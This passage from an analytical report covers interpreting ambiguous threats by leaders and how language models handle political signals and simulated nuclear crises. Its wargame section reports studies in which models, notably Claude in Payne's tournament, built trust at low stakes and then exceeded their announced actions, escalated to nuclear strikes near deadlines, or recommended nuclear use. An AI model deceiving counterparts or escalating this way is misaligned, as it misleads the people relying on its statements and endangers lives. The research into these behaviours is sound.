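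Even a consistent pattern of warnings after Western actions doesn't establish intent. A warning issued the day after the West sends tanks is a reaction to the tanks, but it may also be an attempt to prevent a later delivery of aircraft. A leader seriously considering escalation and one who only wanted to look tough on television would both issue such a warning. Successful warnings are also hard to identify in the data, because the Western actions they prevented never happened. Alberque and Hoffmann (2024) concluded in *Decoding Russian Nuclear Rhetoric* that nuclear intimidation "certainly has had some initial effect" on the West.

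The finding does help with judging individual statements. A red line with no apparent trigger would deserve more attention than one that Russian officials repeat after almost every aid package. The repeated one is weak evidence, like the routine American assurance that Taiwan policy has not changed.

A model cannot learn from text which Russian statements precede nuclear use, because none ever has. Nor can it assume that angrier language means greater danger. The analytics group OpenMinds measures aggressive rhetoric with its Russian Threat Index, which peaked at 120 points in September 2024, according to Kyiv Post. That was 40 percent above its previous high in October 2022, so an adviser who followed the index would have been more worried in 2024 than during the 2022 episode, the only one Perkovich considers serious.

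### Threats that leave something to chance

R6 warnings can work even if nobody believes that Russia would deliberately start a nuclear war over an arms delivery. As Thomas Schelling explained, a leader who can't credibly threaten national suicide can still credibly create a risk that events will get out of everyone's control. The other side then has to decide whether to keep adding to that shared risk.

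Suppose a country that supports Ukraine values sending a new missile at 1 and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. It should send the missile only if doing so adds less than a 0.1 percent chance of war. Moscow can therefore deter the country without making war look likely, as long as the country can't rule out an added risk of one in a thousand. Perkovich adds that people fear nuclear war in a way that such calculations don't capture, which makes vague reminders of it even more effective.

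Stulberg and De Spiegeleire prefer to explain red-line talk as reflexive control, a Soviet concept for shaping an opponent's picture of the situation so that the opponent freely chooses what suits the other side. Schelling's kind of threat depends on a real risk to both sides, whereas reflexive control needs only the impression of risk, which confusion about where the red lines are can help create. They warn against "mirror imaging", the assumption that Russian leaders use threats as Western leaders would. They think explicit nuclear threats fit Schelling's theory better.

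Reflexive control is difficult to test because almost any outcome fits it. The researchers count the method as successful if the West holds back and as self-defeating if the West sends more weapons, which they found it often did. Stulberg had proposed the reflexive control reading in a talk announced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Putin's Red Lines* (2025), more than a year before the 2026 presentation, so the new analysis is not an independent discovery of it.

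If the theory is right, however, anyone trying to shape a government's perceptions would also want to shape the output of the AI systems it uses to read official texts. A ministry in Moscow could raise a threat index at almost no expense by telling 20 officials to post the same warning. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, also uses Russia as a case and argues that AI adds speed, opacity and algorithmic bias to nuclear decisions, in which the two sides may already reason about deterrence differently.

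### Why vague threats wear out, and why that may be dangerous

ICDS, an Estonian research centre, calls ambiguity a "wasting asset". In 2022 fear of escalation held Western governments back. By 2024 they had approved more advanced weapons and relaxed the limits on their use, and Ukraine was striking targets in Crimea and sometimes inside Russia without the response that Moscow had implied. Allies agreed more closely on Russia's real thresholds, and the public had got used to Russia's nuclear rhetoric. In the example above, the supporter sent the missile because its estimate of the added risk had fallen below one in a thousand.

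The Jamestown Foundation's *The West Must Carefully Consider True Meaning of Putin’s Red Lines* (2024) advised Western states to take note of new threats but go ahead with their plans, arguing that Putin was afraid of drastic steps. DePetris (2024) disagreed, arguing in *The Claim That Russia Doesn’t Possess Any Solid Red Lines* that the evidence did not support the idea that Russia would never enforce a red line.

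Both sides can cite the absence of nuclear war so far, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the West crosses 20 supposed red lines and no nuclear war follows. If each crossing carried a 0.05 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of that outcome was 99 percent. If each carried a 0.2 percent chance, which is above the supporter's limit, it was still 96 percent. The outcome is only 1.03 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so it barely helps analysts distinguish an acceptable policy from a reckless one.

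Twenty ignored ultimatums are good evidence that Putin does not act on ultimatums of that kind in those circumstances. They provide little evidence about accidents or about what he would do if he faced a collapse, just as Sadat's empty deadlines provided little evidence about what he would do once his army was ready. A system should estimate the risk of deliberate nuclear use separately from the risk of loss of control, because the same history changes the two estimates by very different amounts.

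Habituation can also tempt the side whose threats no longer work to escalate. ICDS notes that Moscow has so far avoided more concrete steps, such as visibly changing its nuclear deployments, that might have restored uncertainty. In 2023 Sergei Karaganov, a foreign policy thinker whom CEPA's *Russians Will Accept Nuclear Doomsday* describes as Kremlin-approved, went much further and proposed a pre-emptive nuclear strike on Europe, mentioning the Polish city of Poznan as a target. Karaganov cannot order such a strike, but a reader who has learned to ignore all nuclear talk would also ignore similar statements from someone who can.

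### The submarine order of August 2025

In late July 2025 President Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, called this a step towards war. Trump told him to "watch his words". Medvedev responded by referring to the "Dead Hand", a Soviet-era system for launching Russia's missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

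On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements "are more than just that". The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) noted that he did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, and that the United States always has nuclear-armed submarines on patrol. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped on White House peace* (2025) reported that the navy and the Pentagon declined to comment on whether any submarines had moved.

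News outlets added details that were not in Trump's post. Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) placed the submarines near Russian waters, and DW (2025) had to correct its account of where they were going. An AI system that read the headlines but not the post would have recorded a movement toward Russia that nobody had announced.

Perkovich's four questions about words show how much the speakers differed. The answers in this table are a rough application of his method.

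| Question | Putin, September 2022 | Medvedev, July 2025 | Trump, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the speaker order a launch? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is there a clear demand? | Yes | No | No |
| Do losses meet the criteria for nuclear use? | Possibly | No | No |
| Is immediate action necessary? | Possibly | No | No |

Medvedev's post was the most lurid of the three and the least important. His job gives him no authority over a launch, though he still matters because Putin may let him try out language that the Kremlin can disown. Putin was the person to watch on the Russian side, and his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, did not reply until 4 August. Shelton (2025), in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, reports that Peskov urged everyone to be very cautious with nuclear rhetoric and said that American submarines "are always on alert in any case". Russia gave up nothing by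 saying this, and it could treat the order as no change.

Analysts disagreed about how much Trump's order meant. In *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*, Heather Williams of the think tank CSIS called it a "perfect example" of cheap talk because outsiders cannot verify where the submarines are. She thought it mainly served domestic audiences and Trump's wish to pressure Moscow. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, saw a calculated response. The post gave Medvedev's correct title, which Trump did not seem to know in an interview soon afterwards, and Trump later used "we" when explaining it. Lavikainen inferred that national security staff had helped, and that the order probably raised the fleet's readiness somewhat. He considered the signal useful because ignoring nuclear threats might suggest that they could succeed at a critical moment.

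Trump could have published the same post without moving either submarine, so even though staff may well have helped with the wording, their help is no evidence that a submarine changed course. He also promised nothing further, so he could not be punished politically for backing down. The post shows that he was willing to answer a Russian nuclear taunt in kind, which he had not done since returning to office.

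On the same day as Peskov's remarks, Russia's foreign ministry announced that it no longer felt bound by the limits of the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The policy was probably not devised in retaliation for the submarines, although Medvedev encouraged that impression by telling opponents to "expect further steps". Williams notes that Russia had suspended the treaty in 2019 and that many of the grievances in the announcement were old, and three days would have been very little time to develop a new missile policy. The announcement was still the more consequential of that week's statements, because it removed a stated limit on what Russia would deploy.

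### The nuclear-testing post of October 2025

TribLive reported that Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, on 21 October 2025 and held nuclear launch drills the next day. A week later Putin announced a test of the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. On 30 October, minutes before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing" American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes, and that the process would begin immediately.

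In Trump's order, "testing" could mean setting off a nuclear explosion, which the United States has not done since 1992, or firing a missile without a warhead, which it does regularly. The White House would not clarify which, according to Good Morning America's *What does Trump mean by 'nuclear testing?'* (2025). The context suggested he meant missiles, since Russia had just tested delivery systems and Trump wanted to test "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025) observed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the order also went to the wrong department for a nuclear explosion, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves. They found that later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which kind of test he meant.

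The word "immediately" was another clue, because the Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) estimated that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained nuclear tests. On that estimate, no such explosion could happen before late October 2028, although preparations could start immediately. The United States would also have had reason to hesitate, since experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow with their own tests and catch up.

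Trump's words were the best guide to what American policy might become, because he could overrule everyone else. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, was a better source on what would happen in the following months, because his department would have had to carry out any tests. The American Institute of Physics quotes him as saying he thought the plan was for "system tests" and that "these are not nuclear explosions".

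Peskov repeated an earlier warning from Putin that Moscow would resume nuclear tests if others did so first, as PBS's *Trump appears to suggest the U.S. will resume testing nuclear weapons* reported. Russia did not have to decide whether Trump meant missile tests or nuclear explosions, because the warning would make sense either way. Restating an existing position carried little risk, though Putin might look weak if the United States tested a weapon and Russia did not. In the SWP and Prague scheme, a hint at resuming tests would be R4, well short of a threat to use nuclear weapons.

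Uncertainty about nuclear testing has outlasted the news about the post. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant marked 30 years since the UN adopted a treaty banning nuclear tests, which 179 countries have ratified but which is still not in force. Its article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) blamed the Trump administration's approach for putting the voluntary halt to testing in doubt. On 24 September Russia's foreign ministry said it was especially alarmed by American statements about starting to prepare for nuclear tests, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). RT's *Rusia ante preparativos de EE.UU. para ensayos nucleares* (2026) added that Russia would be forced to respond. The Russian state owns both RIA Novosti and RT, so they are good sources for Moscow's position but poor ones for what the United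 States is preparing.

A forecaster therefore needs separate questions about an American nuclear explosion and about preparations for one. "Will the United States resume testing?" mixes the two, which can make even physical evidence misleading. A week after the Russian complaint, Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test. The experiment was meant to improve detection of secret tests like those China is alleged to conduct. Software that searched for "nuclear", "test" and "explosion" would find all three words in reports of the experiment and could easily misclassify it as the start of what Trump had announced.

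## How language models read and answer signals in tests and simulated crises

RuBase does not seem to have published error rates for its labels of Russian statements. Other researchers have tested language models on political language that people had already interpreted, which lets them count the models' mistakes. Researchers have also put models into simulated crises and recorded how they respond to threats.

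### Finding what a politician implies

In *Generating Interpretations of Policy Announcements*, Marfurt, Thornton and colleagues (2024) tested models on the task closest to a foreign ministry's. They paired American policy announcements about Russia from 1993 to 2016 with annotators' interpretations. They gave some models, including small ones, extra training on these pairs (fine-tuning), while large general-purpose models saw only a few examples in the prompt. The small fine-tuned models interpreted the announcements better than the large ones, and size was not the main factor.

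The large models learned the format and roughly matched how often each category of interpretation occurred, but matching these frequencies doesn't show that they interpreted individual announcements correctly. If ten of 100 announcements are warnings, a model could match that frequency by labeling ten others as warnings.

Politicians often imply claims without stating them. Paci, Panunzi and Pezzelle (2025), in *They want to pretend not to understand*, tested whether models could explain such claims. They used IMPAQTS, a collection of Italian political speeches from 1946 to 2023 in which linguists noted what the speakers implied. In one example, a speaker warns against "another government that is a slave to the banks", which implies that the previous one was.

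The researchers prepared nearly 32,000 such passages and tested four models: GPT-4o mini, Aya Expanse 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. When the models chose among four explanations, the best one scored more than 20 percentage points below the estimated ceiling. When they wrote their own explanations, the best one was fully correct only a quarter of the time. All four models were small by 2025 standards and newer ones have superseded them, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

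The test also excluded vagueness, because the corpus defines it too broadly, and a type of implied meaning that can depend on intonation, because the models saw only transcripts. Both matter when interpreting leaders. The president's remark about the strait, for example, included a "maybe" and came with a smile. A model could score perfectly on this test without having to recognise strategic ambiguity.

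In *IMPOLS at EVALITA 2026*, Gregori, Paci and Saccone (2026) ran a newer competition on the same speeches. Systems had to detect questionable implied content and then classify it. The scores account for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Best trained system | Qwen2.5-7B with a simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that a passage implies something questionable | 0.95 | 0.46 |
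| Tell a suggested claim from one taken for granted | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Identify the type of suggestion | 0.64 | 0.29 |

A tiny model that one team had trained from scratch won the detection task. On the next task, which was to classify the kind of implication, it put every passage in the same category and scored 0.22, worse than the simple prompt. Noticing that a politician is implying something is evidently a different skill from classifying the implication.

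Gregori and colleagues concluded that a language model with a simple prompt cannot easily do these tasks. But they tried only one small, older model this way, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current ones. Their finding about which passages are hard is more likely to hold for newer models. In the second task, 29 of the 31 suggestions that the best system misclassified depended on the particular situation in which the politician was speaking. The meaning of leaders' ambiguous remarks usually depends on the situation too.

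### Irony and sarcasm

Tests of sarcasm give similar results. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises SarcasmBench, which compared eleven large language models with eight smaller models trained for the task, using six datasets. GPT-4 did best among the large models, but the smaller ones did better still. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and has long been superseded, so its result is no reason to think that a current model would miss Reagan's joke about bombing Russia. *RAM-SD* (2026) already describes large models as the state of the art in detecting sarcasm, though sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weaker on cultural nuance.

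Asking a model to reason step by step is a common way to improve its answers. It helped with the Italian speeches when models had to write their own explanations, but it could make results worse on SarcasmBench. *The Register Gap* (2026) attributes the worse results to people recognising sarcasm all at once rather than through a chain of logic. A ministry therefore can't assume that a longer explanation means a better reading of a joke.

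*The Register Gap* also notes that Nigerian speakers often mark sarcasm by switching from standard English into Pidgin. Test collections built only from English or from Western sources do not capture this, and an advisory system that worked from a translation into standard English would miss the switch.

Models can also mistake literal language for metaphor. PsyPost's *Trump's speeches stump AI* describes a study in which ChatGPT treated "Iron Dome", the name of Israel's missile defence system, as a metaphor in a speech by President Trump. In a crisis, a model that took a literal statement about a weapon as a figure of speech could miss a real signal.

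### Claude's judgements of policy statements

In *Using AI to test policy language*, the economist Monica de Bolle (2026) kept a policy the same and changed who announced it, what they called it or when they acted. She then asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how people would react. She doesn't specify which version of Claude she used.

Claude gave a 25 to 40 percent chance of a meaningful shift in the yield on ten-year government bonds if the chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said that American interest rates were appropriate. It put the chance near zero if anyone else said the same thing. This is a sensible way to treat authority. Perkovich's questions about nuclear threats likewise include whether the speaker can order a launch.

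Claude's distrust of stronger wording may be right for central banks, but it would be riskier to apply to state leaders. When the chair said "no conditions" would justify an earlier change, Claude cut its rating of the chair's credibility from seven out of ten to three, reasoning that the bank might be unable to keep that promise. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders who issued unambiguous ultimatums had almost always resolved to fight, so a system that distrusted every absolute statement would discount some of the most serious threats.

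De Bolle also asked about Trump's 25 percent tariff on semiconductors from Taiwan.

| What happened after the announcement | Claude's estimate that the tariff would last 12 months |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 25–35% |
| Trump doubled it within 72 hours | 28% |
| Trump paused it for 72 hours to negotiate | 62% |

De Bolle describes the second figure as a fall, but it lies inside the first range. The rise to 62 percent is much larger. Claude's explanation was that the pause turned a "likely bluffed threat" into a "credible but negotiable commitment". Checking whether that is true of Trump's tariffs would require looking at his record, and the experiment did not compare Claude's estimates with any outcomes. De Bolle got consistent answers when she repeated the prompts, which suggests there was little noise but doesn't show that the answers were accurate, since a model can make the same mistake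 every time.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) studied bluffing by having language models lead rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model worked through three steps:

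1. It assessed the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. It announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do.

Both sides moved at the same time. Each saw the other's announcement only on the next turn, alongside the action the other had taken.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value for scoring, but the models saw only the descriptions. Returning all forces to their starting positions scores 0, artillery exchanges 60, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450 and strategic nuclear war 1,000.

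| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. Claude did so much more often for minor actions than for serious ones. When it took an action below 200 points, it had announced something similar 84 percent of the time. When it took one between 200 and 500 points, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time, and above 500 points it did so 60 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Claude's opponents could see its recent record but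 did not adapt.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the contrast. It counted an action as a match if it was within 50 points of the announcement on the scale. A country that announced artillery exchanges and then launched all-out conventional war would count as keeping its word, because the two are only 40 points apart. Near the top of the scale, most neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so almost any departure from the announcement counts as a broken promise.

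The figures also sort turns by what Claude did, whereas a foreign ministry has to judge a statement before it knows what the speaker will do. In one game, Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, worth 175 points, but instead threatened the opponent's cities, worth 850. That turn counts among Claude's grave actions, but an opponent who heard the announcement would have expected a milder one. To know how far to trust Claude's mild announcements, a ministry would need to know how often extreme actions followed them, and the announcements could be much less reliable than the 84 percent figure suggests.

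GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents were too mild by 43 points on average, and Gemini's were too harsh by 55. Claude's were almost unbiased. GPT-5.2 also attributed Claude's tendency to exceed its announcements to "poor self-calibration", without considering that it might be deliberate. This resembles the mirror imaging that Stulberg and De Spiegeleire warn against.

Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent moved to a milder action on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude only 34, but opponents backed down at nearly the same rate for both. These figures don't show whether threats helped or hurt, because that depends on how often opponents chose milder actions without being threatened.

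### Failures on the final turn

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 points. Opponents had seen it hold back earlier in the same game and were unprepared for the escalation.

In one game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini cited this mismatch and predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. It announced the campaign truthfully that turn, but Gemini could not see the announcement until it was too late to act on it. Under Payne's rules, random accidents could push a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and an accident turned the strikes into strategic nuclear war.

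In another game, which ended on turn 5 of a possible 15, Gemini wrote of GPT-5.2, "Their 'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike," but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, the last step before strategic war, and another accident turned this into a full attack. Payne concludes that Gemini identified the risk but could not factor it into its forecast.

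That conclusion needs some qualification, because GPT-5.2 still chose a threat, although a far graver one than Gemini had predicted. Gemini also had to name a single action, so its prediction could not show how likely it rated the alternatives. Suppose it assigned a 50 percent probability to a nuclear threat, 30 percent to a nuclear strike and 20 percent to something milder. "Nuclear threat" would be the right single answer, but the possibility of a strike should dominate any plan for the next turn.

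Claude made a similar error on turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was close to winning. It read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It also wrote that "desperation may override those constraints" and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

In the games that ended on turns 11 and 19, each one turn before the deadline, GPT-5.2 had held back while it could still safely wait. By the end it was losing and had almost no time left to recover, so its earlier restraint was poor evidence of what it would do next. Israeli analysts faced the same difficulty with Sadat, who had let earlier deadlines pass. The tournament also showed that a model can write down why a record may no longer apply and still base its forecast on that record.

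### Why no model conceded anything

Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

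A simpler explanation is the rules of the games. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and territory determined who won. The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, backing down would look like weakness and lose the country its allies; according to another, survival required "decisive nuclear action". No rule rewarded a settlement, so making concessions would have been a poor strategy.

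But the rules can't explain everything. The smallest concession, a symbolic gesture of restraint, was worth −5 points, barely different from the 0 that models sometimes chose, and would have lost them very little territory.

### Why other studies find less escalation

In 2024, before Payne's tournament, Rivera and colleagues used five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, to run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All of the models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, was the worst.

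Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran a version of this wargame to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They deliberately used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. One change lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Others added fewer than about 50 words to its instructions.

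| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for a strategy that balances aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can control much of the escalation in such a game, at least with this model. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a lower escalation score does not necessarily reflect better judgement. An instruction to look for ways to de-escalate may soften the model's response to a real attack as well as to a bluff. A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but does not correct a misreading of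 the threat.

For an earlier paper, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a choice between negotiating, matching the opponent and escalating. They rarely escalated, doing so in at most 6.4 percent of answers in any version of a scenario. Unlike in the tournament, escalating had the same expected value as the other options, and no opponent could raise the stakes with its next move.

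The wording of a border dispute still affected the models' choices, even though the odds were identical. They chose to match the opponent in 74.8 percent of answers when the description stressed what the country could lose, and in 32.5 percent when it stressed what the country could gain. None of the answers to the English version escalated the dispute, but a few of the answers to the French version did.

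Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, asked seven models for recommendations in 400 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the main role. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended more forceful action for the United States and Britain than for China and Russia. These models, too, have newer successors.

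The same research group at CSIS and the company Scale AI later studied nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers about escalation, depending on the model. Every model recommended using them in less than 2 percent of these answers.

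GPT-5.2 took part in both this benchmark and Payne's tournament, where it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 64 percent of its games. Part of the gap between the two results exists because the tournament figure counts games, while the benchmark figure counts answers. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, it would use them at least once in 26 percent of 15-turn games. The rest probably comes from the tournament's deadlines, its rewards for escalating and an opponent that was escalating too, all in a crisis that could build over many turns instead of being posed in a single question.

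In the nuclear benchmark, the models' answers also varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, the United States got the more forceful advice. The two studies used different models and options, so neither result establishes a lasting national bias. Some differences may also be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

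### Comparison with human players

A model that escalates may only be doing what people would do in its place. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students at American universities, in scenarios that included tensions over Taiwan and over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

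The fall in agreement is partly due to the study's design. A scenario about a wildfire in the United States produced the most agreement but had only one round, so it raised the first figure and not the second. The Arctic scenario, which centred on Greenland, produced the least agreement. Disagreement with the students isn't necessarily error, because their choices don't define the correct answers, and experienced officials might choose differently.

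Both the students and the models took more severe actions in the second round, so some escalation over time is not unique to models. But the models' explanations mostly focused on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and seldom considered an adversary's possible aims. An official who judged the advice by its tone might not notice how severe the recommended actions had become.

### From playing a leader to advising one

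Payne's tournament is weak evidence that a model would advise a government to use nuclear weapons. A player has to win under the rules it is given, but an adviser can recommend a settlement, ask for more information or offer several options. Benchmarks that ask for recommendations are closer to advisory work, but their fixed answer choices leave out much of what an adviser would say. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some questions about arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

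The models' forecasts are more informative, because an advisory system also has to predict an opponent's next move from a record of words and deeds. Relying on an old record near a deadline would be as dangerous for an adviser as for a player. But the opponents in the tournament were also language models, and how well a system predicts GPT-5.2 may not indicate how well it would predict a president.

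The tournament's signals were also much easier to interpret than real ones. Each announcement included a clear choice from a list, so a player had to judge whether the other side was sincere but seldom had to work out what the announcement meant. The tests on Italian speeches and sarcasm have the opposite limitation, because they measure whether a model understands the words but not whether it can predict what the speaker will do next. Officials trying to interpret "Maybe we just close the strait" need to do both. None of these studies compared a model's estimate of how likely a real leader was to act on an ambiguous remark with what actually happened.

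Sensitivity to wording is probably the finding that applies most directly to advisory work, because officials will write the questions. A prime minister who asks how to avoid losing access to the strait may get firmer advice than one who asks how to secure it, even if the facts are the same. Officials may also add pressure without meaning to. In the nuclear benchmark, three of the eight models made nuclear recommendations more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the prompt said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response.

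A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts about escalation. In 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once and received a nuclear recommendation would not know that the model might recommend a non-nuclear option if asked again.

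## How sure an advisory system should be

To test a language model on real leaders, a foreign ministry needs past statements labelled by whether the leader meant them. It can look up whether the leader acted on a statement, but not whether the leader meant it. This labelling problem limits how sure an advisory system can be.

### The labelling problem

Even good archives may not settle what a leader intended. Mao's telegrams of October 1950 show that he changed course more than once within two weeks, so even a historian who has read them can't confidently label Zhou Enlai's warning sincere or a bluff. A ministry could ask experts to label old statements, but a model trained on those labels would learn to predict the experts' judgments, including their mistakes. Many of Acheson's colleagues, for example, would have labelled Zhou's warning a bluff.

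Threats that work are even harder to label, because the leader never has to carry them out. If no attack follows a warning, the warning may have prevented one, or the other side may never have planned to attack. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies of deterrence for not dealing adequately with this kind of problem.

The resulting uncertainty can be very large. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something or face military force. The target complied fully in 87 of them, so these cases provide little evidence of what the challenger would have done if the target had refused. Suppose challengers carried out 40 of the other 123 threats and were bluffing in the remaining 83 (these two figures are invented). The same historical record would then fit a world in which 19 percent of all the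 threats were serious, if challengers were bluffing in all 87 successful cases, or 60 percent, if they were serious in all 87.

Forecasts of dated events avoid much of this problem if the questions are exact. The ministry can ask, "Will the president's navy stop tankers from using the strait for at least 24 hours before midnight on Friday?" It should also decide in advance which shipping data will settle the answer. To account for threats that work, it can also ask, "Will the navy close the strait if the neighbour still holds the trawlers on Thursday?" If the neighbour releases them before then, the ministry cancels this question instead of recording another empty threat.

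The system can still offer a guess about intent, such as "the president has probably not decided", which may help a diplomat choose what to say. But the guess belongs in a separate field, outside the score.

A ministry should also wait until a forecast's deadline to score it, even if the event happens sooner. Suppose a system gives each of 100 threats a 20 percent chance of leading to action by December. By June, leaders have acted on eight, and the other 92 are still open. If the ministry scores only those eight, every outcome is "yes" and the system looks far too cautious. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) finds a milder version of this bias on Metaculus, a website for forecasting world events. Including 35 events that had happened before their scheduled date raised the apparent frequency of "yes" outcomes by 1.47 percentage points.

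### What the threat and sanctions records count

Targets fully gave in to 41 percent of the threats in Sechser's collection, but this success rate is not a base rate for how often challengers carry out their threats. The more useful result is that threats succeeded 50 percent of the time when the challenger also mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and 12.5 percent of the time when it did not. This fits the theory of costly signals, although only 48 threats came without such a display.

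Sechser also left out most of the statements that puzzle foreign ministries. He required an explicit demand, because a target might ignore a vague threat after misunderstanding it. "Maybe we just close the strait" contains no demand, so it would not qualify. He also excluded warnings meant to preserve the existing situation, such as Zhou's in 1950, which came before American forces had entered North Korea. Sechser did keep threats that look like bluffs in retrospect, because people at the time could not have known.

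States also choose which disputes to enter, and this can distort even a simple comparison, a problem Fearon took up in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002). In Sechser's data, nuclear-armed states succeeded in only 18 percent of their threats against states without nuclear weapons, while other threats succeeded 46 percent of the time. Sechser suspects that targets resist powerful challengers to protect their reputations. But the states most afraid of a nuclear power may also have given in before it made a formal threat, which would leave only the stubborn ones in the data.

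The record for economic sanctions is larger. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, list 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these, or 60 percent, and only threatened them in 567. Some governments imposed sanctions without threatening them first, so the 60 percent overstates how often governments carried out their threats. According to *The TIES Database*, a Game Theory 101 lecture page on the same data, governments never imposed almost half of the sanctions they threatened.

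Many of those unfulfilled threats had worked. In 262 cases the target gave in, at least partly, or the two sides settled while sanctions were still only a threat.

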